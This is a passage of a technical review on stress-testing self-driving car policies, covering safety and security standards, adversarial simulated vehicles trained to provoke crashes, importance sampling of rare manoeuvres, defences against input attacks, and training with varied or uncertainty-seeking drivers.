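The pickup could move exactly the same way in all three columns, and the cars' recordings might be indistinguishable. In the careless driver's case, an investigator would want to know whether the driver had waited for Waymo cars or chosen a route where they were common. Without such evidence, the driver has knowingly created a danger, which may well be blameworthy but is not clearly an attack.

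A deliberate obstruction would have a different aim from the deliberate copy. If the driver parked the tow truck and pickup across both lanes to make automated cars wait, a car that stopped safely would avoid a collision but could not get through. The obstruction would be intentional even if it exploited no mistake in the software.

Developers can expect more cases that are hard to foresee. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, deployed in 15 US cities so far, keep meeting situations they have no script for.

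### Testing, repair and responsibility under two standards

Accidental failures and malicious attacks fall roughly under separate standards. ISO assigns shortcomings of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 also covers hazards caused by unexpected behaviour that results from decision-making algorithms or "divergent human expectations". The Tartu policy diverged from human expectations in this way when it gave way on the main road, where a human would expect the side-road car to wait.

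The standards also measure risk differently. In ISO 21448, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. One example it gives of an acceptance criterion is an average accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. In ISO/SAE 21434, risk combines an attack's impact with its feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out. Suppose ordinary drivers perform a fatal manoeuvre once in 10 million kilometres, but anyone with a hired van could perform it at will. The manoeuvre may add very little to the accident rate, but it is highly feasible as an attack.

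Neither standard clearly covers a driver who deliberately causes a crash only through how they drive, without touching the victim's electronics. ISO 21448 excludes acts that aim at harm. ISO/SAE 21434 concerns the security of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It defines a weakness broadly, as any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a weakness becomes a vulnerability if someone can exploit it as part of an attack. A policy that reliably mishandles a certain cut-in seems to meet that description. But most readers would think first of hacked software, and developers who read the standard that narrowly could leave this kind of attack out of both their safety and security analyses.

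The boundary is unlikely to change soon. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2021 first edition of ISO/SAE 21434 are both current, though ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the joint ISO and SAE working group, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change in scope.

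A tester who draws other road users' behaviours at random estimates how often accidents will happen, provided that the draws resemble real traffic. But such a test can easily miss a rare manoeuvre that an informed attacker could use every time. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that resistance to random corruption is not evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts. They classify a test that uses a fixed disturbance against a fixed defence as non-adaptive. To support a claim of resistance to an adaptive attacker, the tester has to let the attacker learn about the defence and try again.

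If a search finds a manoeuvre that always causes a crash, it shows that an attack is possible, but not how often ordinary drivers do the same thing. A developer who fixes weaknesses in the order an attacker would find them might spend months on a bizarre swerve while a common cut-in keeps causing accidents.

Some repairs help in both cases. In the earlier braking example, a 25.5-metre gap protects the ego vehicle from a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², whatever the leader's motive. But the longer gap makes it easier for opportunistic drivers to cut in, and each cut-in removes the extra distance.

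Other measures work only against attackers. Suppose a developer has ten policies, each of which fails in a different 1% of manoeuvres, and the car secretly picks one at random for each trip. An attacker who knows all ten but not the current choice can cause a crash only 1 time in 10 instead of every time. A random manoeuvre by an ordinary driver still causes a crash 1% of the time. Keeping the software secret and threatening attackers with prosecution also don't prevent a crash when the driver ahead brakes for a dog. To prevent that crash, the developer has to improve the policy or make the car leave more room.

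Responsibility is less clear-cut than the definitions. An attacker is to blame for an attack, but a developer who knew about the weakness and left it in place may share the blame. In an accident, the other driver's mistake doesn't excuse the failure of a policy that should have coped with it. The Phoenix pickup was being towed improperly, but Waymo still changed its software and filed a recall after consulting the US road safety regulator.

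## Adversarial vehicles as a test of driving policies

A tester can measure how badly a policy handles a dangerous manoeuvre by staging it in every episode, but someone has to think of the manoeuvre first. Adversarial vehicles partly automate that step. A learning algorithm trains a simulated vehicle to make the ego vehicle fail, and may find manoeuvres that the tester had not considered. The method builds on research into games between simulated robots.

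### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) tested whether an opponent could defeat a trained policy through its behaviour alone, without tampering with the policy's inputs. The researchers trained new opponents for 20 million steps against policies that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner's usual opponent won 47% of games. The new opponent won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner's policy responded with bad actions.

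To check whether the new opponent was winning only by getting in the way, the group replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, ordinary one. The runner then won 99% of games against the new opponent, although the same change made the runner lose more often to the usual one. The new opponent had been winning because of how the runner's policy reacted to the opponent's posture.

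Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, but as much as 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Most of the policies could therefore cope with opponents that were merely odd. A test with an adversarial vehicle should also include a vehicle that behaves randomly, for comparison.

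In these games, one robot's gain is the other's loss. The group avoided driving because driving is partly cooperative and even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable. A driver determined to hit another car often can, so a tester has to decide which crashes are evidence of a weakness in the policy.

### How a tester trains an adversarial vehicle

The tester first trains the ego vehicle's policy in the usual way and then freezes its weights. This is realistic because, as Gleave and colleagues note, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. The tester then adds the adversarial vehicle and rewards it when the ego vehicle fails or comes close to failing.

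Other drivers were part of the environment when the ego vehicle was learning. Now the ego vehicle is part of the adversary's environment:

P_adv(s′ | s, u) = Σ π(a | s) · D(s′ | s, a, u), summed over a

Here u is the adversary's action, π(a | s) is the probability that the frozen policy takes action a, and D is the physical dynamics. Any other cars behave in a fixed way, so D can include them. Since π does not change, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. Training only requires acting and observing the result, not access to the policy's weights.

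Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, used a simple version of this set-up. The ego vehicle follows another car on a straight highway and tries to stay two seconds behind it. The adversary is the car in front, and its only control is its own acceleration. At each step of 0.04 seconds it receives

reward = min(1 / headway, 100)

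where the headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. The reward is 0.5 at a headway of two seconds, 2 at half a second and 10 at a tenth of a second. The adversary therefore receives useful feedback long before it causes a crash. If it were rewarded only for crashes, it would learn nothing until it caused one by luck.

The researchers limited the leader's acceleration to between −6 and +2 m/s² and kept its speed within a set range, so that it could not stop dead or drive at impossible speeds. The adversary stays in its lane ahead of the ego vehicle, so in every collision the ego vehicle runs into the car in front and is at fault. Kuutti and colleagues criticise an earlier study whose adversary approached the ego vehicle from behind at high speed. A collision of that kind is very hard to avoid and does not necessarily reveal a weakness in the car that was hit.

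In freer traffic, the reward has to discourage ramming. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their adversary +1 if only the ego vehicle crashed, +0.5 if both crashed, −1 if only the adversary crashed and 0 otherwise. The highest reward is for provoking the ego vehicle into hitting something else, but ramming it still earns +0.5. If the adversary could ram the ego vehicle every time, provocation would earn more on average only if it worked more than half the time.

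*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The adversary succeeds only if other vehicles come too close to each other or crash while it keeps a safe distance itself, so ramming counts as a failure. This rule excludes the crudest attacks, but it can also exclude useful tests, such as a badly judged cut-in in which the ego vehicle hits the car that cut in.

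### Failures that ordinary tests missed

Kuutti and colleagues tested two vehicle-following policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate a driver. Both had already completed ten hours of simulated driving without a collision behind a lead vehicle that performed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation policy looked safer in that test because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the reinforcement learning policy's fell to 1.11 seconds.

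The adversarial leader reversed this ranking. The table gives the average number of collisions per training run, based on five runs of 2,500 five-minute episodes for each speed range. Both followers had trained with speeds of 17 to 30 m/s.

| Leader's permitted speed | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
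| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In total, the imitation policy had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement learning policy had 16. All 16 happened when the leader was allowed to exceed 30 m/s, the highest speed in training. This fits the account of out-of-distribution failure, although 16 collisions in 25,000 episodes is a low rate for a leader that was learning to cause them. At that rate, the chance of a collision in ten hours of driving would have been only 7%.

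The absence of collisions at familiar speeds does not prove that the reinforcement learning policy is safe at those speeds, because a longer search might find one. With the 17–35 m/s range, the first collision came after 2,451 episodes on average, just before the search ended.

The collisions also exposed a flaw in the imitation policy. In one run, the leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, and then braked as hard as it could. The follower kept accelerating whenever its headway was above two seconds, even if the leader was already braking and the gap was closing fast. A developer can correct that flaw without knowing how often real drivers would trigger it. Each run tended to settle on a single tactic, which varied between runs, so a tester needs several runs to find more than one weakness.

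Road friction may have caused part of the difficulty. The researchers varied it at random from slippery to dry, and neither car could observe the change. They note that collisions are easier to cause on a slippery road.

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained two cars to cross a T-junction in CARLA using only camera images. They froze both policies and added an adversarial car that turned left across the junction. In training, they rewarded one version of this car for collisions and for driving off the road, and another only for driving off the road. They rated each of 50 test episodes on a scale from 0 (no errors) to 1.

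| Average score for collisions with cars | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 0 |
| Collision-seeking adversary | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Off-road adversary | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Collision-seeking adversary, after retraining against it | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Off-road adversary, after retraining against it | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In this experiment, the adversary that was not rewarded for collisions caused more of them than the one that deliberately pursued the other cars. Its swerving produced camera images unlike those from training, and the two cars drove off course and hit each other as well as the adversary. However, the policies were not strong to begin with, and both sometimes left their lane even without an adversary.

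Retraining against the collision-seeking adversary worked poorly, which Sharif and Marijan attribute to crashes that the cars could not escape and so could not learn from. Retraining against the off-road adversary brought a large improvement, but this may have come from experience with the adversary, from the 45% more driving practice that the cars received, or both. The study did not compare them with cars that received only the extra practice. The researchers also tested the retrained cars against an adversary the cars had already encountered.

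In their August 2025 study, Srinivasan and colleagues followed similar steps on a simulated highway. They trained a PPO policy among IDM cars, trained adversarial cars against it, and then trained a new policy among those adversaries. The original policy earned less reward among the adversarial cars. Across 100 simulations, the new policy earned more reward among them than the original did and drove for longer. The paper gives no crash rates, and the reward also depends on speed and lane choice, so a lower reward does not necessarily mean more crashes.

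An adversary can interfere with the ego vehicle without taking a direct part in its task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (October 2025) trained apparently neutral vehicles to interfere through the shared road. These vehicles had no access to the ego vehicle's reward and could not observe the full state of the traffic at any given moment. A second network learned from the outcomes of whole episodes to estimate the neutral vehicles' reward from what they could observe.

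The tested policies' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The paper's introduction gives smaller falls of 80% and 40%. The reward covered delay as well as damage, so these figures are not crash rates. At the intersection, three of the five other vehicles were adversaries trained to work together, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

### Learned adversaries and simpler searches

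The cross-entropy method searches for failures without reinforcement learning. It draws manoeuvres at random from a template, keeps the ones that come closest to causing a failure, and draws the next batch from around those. Chang, Vargas and their co-workers compared it with an adversary trained by Soft Actor-Critic. Both methods were used to search for ways to cause crashes among vehicles that used adaptive cruise control and a fixed rule for changing lanes. The results therefore compare the search methods but don't show how safe deep reinforcement learning policies are.

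| | Failures found per 1,000 samples | Time per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon, cross-entropy | 527.75 | 3.6 s |
| Single-lane platoon, learned adversary | 103.75 | 7.3 s |
| Multi-lane highway, cross-entropy | 117.75 | 2.2 s |
| Multi-lane highway, learned adversary | 154.75 | 7.2 s |

The learned adversary found about 30% more failures than the cross-entropy method on the multi-lane highway, where it could steer as well as brake, but far fewer in the single lane. Its simulations took longer. If each sample is one simulation, the cross-entropy method found about 3.2 failures a minute on the highway and the learned adversary about 1.3. A tester with limited computing time might therefore prefer the simpler cross-entropy method even on the highway.

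A template for sudden braking produces many kinds of sudden braking but never a swerve. The learned adversary can react to the other vehicles at every step, so it can produce sequences of actions that nobody wrote into a template.

### Unavoidable crashes and unrealistic drivers

An adversary rewarded for collisions will cause both avoidable and unavoidable ones unless its training distinguishes between them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) identifies this as a shared limitation of methods for generating dangerous scenarios, because they mainly aim to maximise the probability of a collision. It warns that training on scenarios where a collision is unavoidable severely reduces a policy's ability to complete trips and drive efficiently in normal traffic.

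Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, search for crashes that a better policy could have avoided. They calculate how much room a car would need if it reacted instantly and braked at its physical limit. When one car follows another, and the follower is no faster than the leader and cannot brake harder, this distance is

d = v_r² / (2a_r) − v_f² / (2a_f)

where v and a are the speed and maximum braking of the rear car (r) and the front car (f). In the earlier braking example, both cars travelled at 25 m/s, and the leader braked at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 6. The formula gives 13.0 metres. The ego vehicle in that example took half a second to react and needed 25.5 metres.

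| Gap when the leader brakes | Could braking prevent a crash? | Does this ego vehicle crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13.0 m | No | Yes |
| 13.0 to 25.5 m | Yes, with a faster reaction | Yes |
| Over 25.5 m | Yes | No |

Ruan and colleagues aim for the middle row, which they call the boundary band. Their full calculation also allows for steering, since a car that cannot stop in time may still be able to swerve. It produces a feasibility score that is negative when no combination of braking and steering would prevent a crash. A separate network learns to estimate how likely the tested policy is to crash. The adversary then maximises the total estimated risk over an episode, J_risk, while keeping the total feasibility score, J_feas, above a threshold ε:

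maximise J_risk, subject to J_feas ≥ ε

Varying ε produces scenarios at different distances from the physical limit. A scenario's total can be acceptable even when a few of its moments are infeasible, so a further rule steers the adversary back when a situation approaches the limit.

In tests with several driving systems, the method raised the collision rate by 6.2 percentage points while keeping the scenarios physically valid. Further training on those scenarios reduced crash rates. The 6.2-point increase measures how well the adversary finds failures, not how dangerous the tested systems would be on a road.

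Checking only whether a crash was physically avoidable can also hide a policy's mistakes. If the ego vehicle has drifted to within 10 metres of a steadily moving vehicle ahead, a crash may be unavoidable at that moment, but the policy caused the short gap. If another car has just cut in 10 metres ahead, the policy may not be at fault. The positions and speeds could be identical in both cases, so the tester has to examine how the gap arose.

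Driving can be feasible but unrealistic. Every acceleration of the leader in the car-following test was within ordinary limits, but few people repeatedly speed up and slow down until they destabilize the car behind. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the sequence of movements as well as each movement. It uses a model of human driving to assign probabilities to a vehicle's possible next movements, then picks dangerous movements from the likely ones. It also uses a learned estimate of feasibility to exclude unavoidable collisions.

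A tester can also check realism after the search. Chang, Vargas and colleagues compared their adversaries with a non-adversarial driver on features such as the share of hard braking or steering and the time spent outside the lane. On the multi-lane highway, the KL divergence from that driver was 0.009 for the learned adversary and 0.087 for the cross-entropy method. The learned adversary looks more normal, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison would also miss differences in timing, because two drivers can brake hard equally often but in very different situations.

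The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central challenge of the field as finding scenarios that expose failures but could actually occur. Loose limits on the adversary produce many crashes that are unlikely in real traffic, while tight limits may exclude the rare, reckless driver the test was supposed to represent.

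### From a found failure to an accident rate

A valid crash found in a search proves that the policy can fail, but it does not show how often the policy would fail in real traffic. In the car-following test, the lead vehicle was learning to cause collisions the whole time, so the 486.6 collisions per 2,500 episodes do not estimate an accident rate.

Importance sampling, which the survey lists among the methods for finding dangerous scenarios, can connect the two. The tester makes dangerous behaviour common in the simulation, and then gives each crash a weight according to how much rarer the behaviour is in real traffic. If behaviour b has frequency p(b) on the road and q(b) in the test, and causes a crash with probability f(b), then

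crash rate on the road = Σ q(b) · [p(b) / q(b)] · f(b), summed over behaviours b

The q(b) terms cancel, which leaves the crash rate for real traffic. The fraction in brackets is the weight.

The earlier cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 ordinary episodes and causes a crash 40% of the time. If the tester makes it happen in half of 1,000 simulated episodes, about 200 of them will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate of crashes from the cut-in is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.004%, which is correct. The tester would need about 6 million episodes of ordinary traffic to estimate this rate equally precisely.

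The calculation works only if the test includes every behaviour that causes crashes on the road. If q(b) is zero for some of them, the test misses the crashes they cause and the estimate is too low. An adversary that uses only one tactic creates this problem. The tester can reduce it by combining several adversaries with ordinary traffic.

Long manoeuvres are harder to weight because an adversary makes a choice at every step, and the weight of the whole manoeuvre is the product of the weights of those choices. Suppose an adversary takes five actions in a row, each with a probability of 50%, and a human driver would take each with a probability of 1%. Each action then has a weight of 0.02, and the whole manoeuvre has a weight of 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. A single crash after fairly normal driving could outweigh millions of crashes caused by this manoeuvre, so the estimate would depend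 heavily on whether the test happened to include such a crash.

The tester also needs to know p(b). If the real frequency of the cut-in is ten times higher than assumed, so is the rate of crashes it causes. Traffic recordings can put an upper limit on the frequency of a manoeuvre even if they contain no examples of it. If a fleet has recorded a million representative kilometres without such a cut-in, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it happens less than about three times per million kilometres. With a 40% chance of a crash each time, it would cause fewer than about 1.2 crashes per million kilometres. That may still be far too many, so a developer might have good reason to fix the weakness before anyone has observed the manoeuvre on a road.

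### Do defences against attacks help with ordinary disturbance?

Much of the research on defending driving policies concerns attacks on their inputs. An adversary alters the positions and speeds that the policy receives, and the policy trains until it can drive despite the alterations. Unusual driving differs from input noise because the policy should react when the car ahead really slows down, but carry on much as before when noise only makes it appear to slow down.

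Two related studies trained policies to turn left across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO while an adversary altered the policies' inputs. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called IGCARL, in which the adversary learns to plan a sequence of alterations that leads to a collision. The driving policy trains against this adversary under one constraint that discourages risky actions when the inputs are correct and another that keeps its actions similar with and without the alterations. The table compares IGCARL's success rate with those of plain PPO and DARRL, an earlier method that also trains against input attacks.

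| Method | No attack | Attack size 0.03 | Attack size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

Fan and colleagues then replaced the adversary with random noise of size 0.05 to simulate ordinary sensor error. IGCARL's actions shifted by no more than 0.15, but DARRL's sometimes shifted by more than 0.2. They conclude that DARRL's resistance to attacks does not carry over well to random noise.

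The size of this effect is hard to judge because the text gives no unit for the shifts. The policy controls acceleration between −7.6 and +7.6 m/s², so a shift of 0.2 would be about 1.5 m/s² if that range is scaled to run from −1 to 1, but barely noticeable if the unit is m/s². The group says random noise may not have severe consequences, and it reports no collision rates for this test.

A policy that is steady under small disturbances can also fail under attack. TD3, another standard method, was the steadiest of the comparison methods when the researchers made small changes to individual observations, but it succeeded in only 5.3% of episodes against the learned adversary's attacks of size 0.05.

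*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced CARRL, which trains against a few well-timed alterations instead of constant ones. The adversary can act in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps. Half of each training batch comes from attacked moments, so that these rare examples are not outnumbered by ordinary ones. Under an attack of size 0.05, CARRL collided in 4.4% of episodes, compared with 50.5% for the best of the other methods.

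The researchers also varied traffic density. They trained with a 0.5 probability that a new vehicle would arrive each second and tested with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. CARRL had the highest success rate in every case. In the denser traffic, it succeeded in nearly all episodes under the weakest attack and in more than half under the strongest. But these tests combined the new density with an input attack, so they do not show how well the policy handles a change in traffic alone. They also did not test changes in driving style, such as braking late or refusing to yield, because the surrounding cars still followed IDM.

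CARRL's resistance may come partly from its lower speed. Without an attack, it averaged 10.98 m/s and PPO averaged 12.97 m/s, and both completed every episode. Braking to a stop from the lower speed takes about 28% less distance, which would help with many kinds of unusual driver. But a slower car also spends longer crossing the path of oncoming traffic. A test with unusual drivers and correct inputs would show which effect matters more.

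Training against attacks can also make ordinary driving worse. In the CARRL paper's tests without attacks, DARRL collided in 18.3% of episodes, while plain PPO had no collisions. Wei and colleagues attribute DARRL's collisions to a shortage of unaltered examples in its training. The IGCARL paper reports only 1.5% for DARRL in a very similar scene, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Another reason to doubt that such defences transfer is that both new methods train the policy to act similarly when its inputs differ slightly, but a small difference may be the first sign that another driver is doing something dangerous. Suppose a policy has learned to ignore changes of up to 0.75 m/s in another car's speed. If that car brakes at 7.6 m/s², the change exceeds this limit after only 0.1 seconds. If a distracted driver slows at 0.5 m/s², the change takes 1.5 seconds to exceed it.

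In a more direct test from the neutral-vehicle experiments, Peng and colleagues gave the ego vehicle at the intersection CAMP, a defence designed for manipulated inputs, and exposed it to their adversarial vehicles. Its success rate fell from 82% to 44% with CAMP and from 72% to 28% without it. CAMP therefore helped somewhat, but it did not prevent most of the damage from the other vehicles' behaviour.

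## Training on a wider range of driver behaviour

Developers can add more unusual drivers to the training traffic, whereas training against altered inputs doesn't change how the other drivers behave. Adding unusual drivers raises p(b), the share of training episodes that contain behaviour b. The policy gets more practice with b, and crashes caused by b reduce its average reward more.

The developer still has to decide which behaviour to add. The simplest method is to vary the drivers' behaviour at random. The developer can also search for situations in which the policy's choice of action is uncertain, or work backwards from the policy's failures.

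### Random variety in Gigaflow

Gigaflow produces different driving styles by giving drivers different rewards, without scripting the styles. Suppose a driver earns a reward of 0.1 for pulling out into a gap safely, but has a 20% chance of crashing. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the expected loss is 0.2 times the collision penalty, so the driver should pull out if its penalty is below 0.4. If the simulator draws penalties uniformly between 0 and 1, 40% of drivers will pull out and the rest will wait.

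Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also randomised the vehicles, which ranged from 0.8 to 7 metres long and differed in top speed, acceleration and response to steering. Traffic lights had random timings, and a fifth of episodes had no traffic lights.

The group also interfered with some cars directly, because varying the rewards does not produce drivers who forget to look. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply and briefly at arbitrary moments. They drove normally between these lapses, so the cars around them had no warning. The group excluded the erratic cars' experience from the training data. It wanted to train a defensive driver that can stay safe without other drivers' cooperation.

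A full training run covers more than a trillion state transitions, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The group estimates the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 for the full 1.6 billion kilometres. Many of the harder skills, such as merging several streams of traffic around a road closure, became reliable only after 90 million kilometres or more.

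The policy then drove in three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result in each. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100. PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored 92.1 in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. On three sets of CARLA routes, Gigaflow's driving scores were 92, 93 and 99 out of 100. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. IDM cars caused most of these collisions, and 41.7% occurred because the scenario began with the ego vehicle already touching something, usually a pedestrian. The group reviewed the collisions itself and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five scenarios.

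These are good results in traffic the policy had never trained with. But the cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of IDM, so most of them are orderly. CARLA is a closer test of unusual behaviour because its routes include staged hazards based on a US catalogue of situations that precede crashes.

In the group's own simulator, the policy drove an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For comparison, US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The simulated test had less random noise than training, and every vehicle's reward weights were set to favour safety. The result therefore measures how safely copies of the policy drive among each other when all of them are set to drive carefully.

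In a separate demonstration, a nearby scripted car either kept a constant speed or did something unexpected. The policy changed lane when the car cut in, and overtook the car when it stopped in the road. These examples show that the policy can respond to such behaviour, but they don't measure how often it fails.

### How much variety random rewards produce

Different reward weights do not guarantee different driving. Sisask and colleagues checked this in their Tartu policy, which they trained with randomly weighted rewards in the style of Gigaflow. Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often. But above a penalty of 0.25, all drivers avoided the edge equally well. Since the simulator drew penalties evenly between 0 and 1, about three quarters of the drivers behaved alike in this respect.

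The collision penalty had a clearer effect. Pairs in which both drivers had a penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. The training traffic included reckless drivers, but the finished policy relied too heavily on others' cooperation.

The Tartu policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained for 57 simulated years, so it may have had too little capacity or practice. The group's paper also describes no drivers who brake for no reason or fail to see others, a difference from Gigaflow's training that could matter.

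*SHRED* (2026) objects that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from the settings given to a single shared network. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians all use the same vehicle model and receive their destinations in the same way. SHRED gives each type of road user its own movement model, rewards and goals.

Wu and colleagues add drivers that the learning policy does not control. Some use IDM in a default, assertive or cautious mode, and may switch modes during an episode. Others use a rule-based planner that simulates several manoeuvres and picks the best. The resulting policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow. On the part of the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, it scored 99.02 and Gigaflow scored 98.4. However, it had also trained on nuPlan's own maps, while Gigaflow had trained on variants of eight CARLA maps, so the added drivers may explain little of the improvement.

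### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

Much of the random variation in driver behaviour produces situations that the policy already handles. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to concentrate the variation where the policy is least certain, by rewarding half of the cars for raising the uncertainty of the cars around them.

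This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant training experience. To estimate it, the researchers run a car's observation through the network five times, randomly switching off 20% of the units in one layer each time. In a familiar situation, the five results should be similar. The estimate, U, is the spread of the five predicted returns plus a measure of how much the five sets of action probabilities differ.

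Each episode has up to 32 cars, all driven by one network. The simulator randomly makes half of them neutral and half of them probing, and an extra input tells the network which role a car has. Neutral cars receive the ordinary driving reward. Probing cars receive it too, plus a bonus at each step:

bonus = ⅓ Σ [U(t) − U(t − 1)], summed over the three nearest cars

If one neighbour's uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other two stay the same, the bonus is 0.1. If that neighbour's uncertainty then stays at 0.4, the next bonus is zero, and if it falls back to 0.1, the probing car loses 0.1. A probing car therefore gains nothing by driving up to a car that is already uncertain, and has to cause new uncertainty to earn a bonus. As the neutral cars learn to handle one behaviour, it stops raising their uncertainty, so the probing cars need to find another.

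Training starts with 750 million steps of ordinary driving. The bonus then grows over 250 million steps and stays at full strength for the last 500 million. Leaving out the initial ordinary driving lowered the final score from 99.41% to 98.84%. In all tests the policy drives in the neutral role.

The table compares this policy with one trained by plain self-play for the same number of steps. In the Waymo scenes, the policy under test drove every car. In nuPlan and Argoverse 2 (another collection of recorded drives), it drove one car while the others replayed their recorded movements. The score is the percentage of cases in which a car reached its goal without a collision.

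| Test and training | Score | Reached goal | Collisions | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, plain self-play | 99.29% | 99.64% | 1.92% | 0.24% |
| Waymo, with probing cars | 99.41% | 99.72% | 2.25% | 0.20% |
| nuPlan, plain self-play | 97.97% | 98.27% | 9.61% | 1.27% |
| nuPlan, with probing cars | 99.12% | 99.24% | 9.53% | 0.44% |
| Argoverse 2, plain self-play | 78.03% | 89.33% | 9.66% | 1.25% |
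| Argoverse 2, with probing cars | 82.39% | 93.05% | 9.84% | 0.69% |

The headline scores improved, but collision rates did not clearly fall. On nuPlan, the score rose by 1.15 percentage points and the share of cars that reached their goal rose by 0.97. Collisions fell by 0.08 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Collisions increased on Waymo and Argoverse 2. Marvi and colleagues report that the method cut failures on Waymo by 17%, counting every case without a perfect outcome as a failure, but the collision rate on the same data rose by 17%. They attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts to make progress, and point out that an overly cautious policy can avoid collisions by never reaching its goal. That is a fair argument for measuring both progress and collisions, but the policy did not become safer on the datasets where it collided more.

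The score is also hard to interpret. A car that collides cannot count towards it, so with a score of 99.12%, at most 0.88% of cases should involve collisions, but the table lists 9.53%. The two figures cannot be shares of the same set of cases under the same definition of a collision. The Waymo rows have a smaller discrepancy of the same kind.

None of the tests used unusual drivers; the replayed drivers had behaved normally in the original traffic. Marvi and colleagues also found that the network's internal states covered 85% more of the available range after training with probing cars. They take this as evidence of richer behaviour, though a network can represent more situations internally without handling them better.

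Their evidence that uncertainty marks difficult situations is stronger. They sorted about 113,000 cases from the Waymo test scenes by the policy's uncertainty and measured how often a car failed by colliding, leaving the road or not finishing. The failure rate was 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth and 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. A simple formula fitted to training scenes also predicted the probability of failure from the uncertainty estimate, with an average error of only 1.4 percentage points. A probing car that raises its neighbours' uncertainty is therefore probably making their task harder. But about 85% of the most uncertain cases still ended without a failure, and all of them came from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy.

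### Restarting before a failure

Once a policy is well trained, more self-play mostly repeats what it already does, including its mistakes. Wei and colleagues started CounterPlay from a policy trained with 100 billion steps of self-play. CounterPlay varies how the ego vehicle responds to other road users and leaves those road users unchanged.

After a failure, the simulator chooses where to restart using the predictions of future reward that the critic made during roughly the last six seconds. It sets a threshold halfway between the highest of these predictions and the prediction at the failure, then restarts from the latest stored moment whose prediction is at or above the threshold. If the highest prediction was 0.8 and the last was 0.2, the threshold is 0.5. Restarting later might leave no time to change the outcome, while restarting much earlier would repeat driving unrelated to the failure.

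The car then retries the task in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The simulator uses the same random draws for each, so that no style looks better because of a lucky draw. After the check that no other vehicle was left worse off, the simulator reruns the best retry with new random draws. About 41% of restarts produced an acceptable retry, and 88% of those succeeded a second time. The policy, set to its normal style, then learns to copy the action probabilities from the successful retry.

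BehaviorBench gives a score out of 100 for each of its eight kinds of traffic. CounterPlay raised the average from 58.53 to 66.61 on 1,000 scenes chosen for their close interactions, and from 66.80 to 75.94 on 1,000 random scenes. The same amount of extra ordinary self-play raised the averages to only 58.69 and 68.20. Wei and colleagues also tried adding older versions of the policy as opponents, but the averages reached only 58.68 and 68.34, evidently because the older versions gave the policy little new to practise with.

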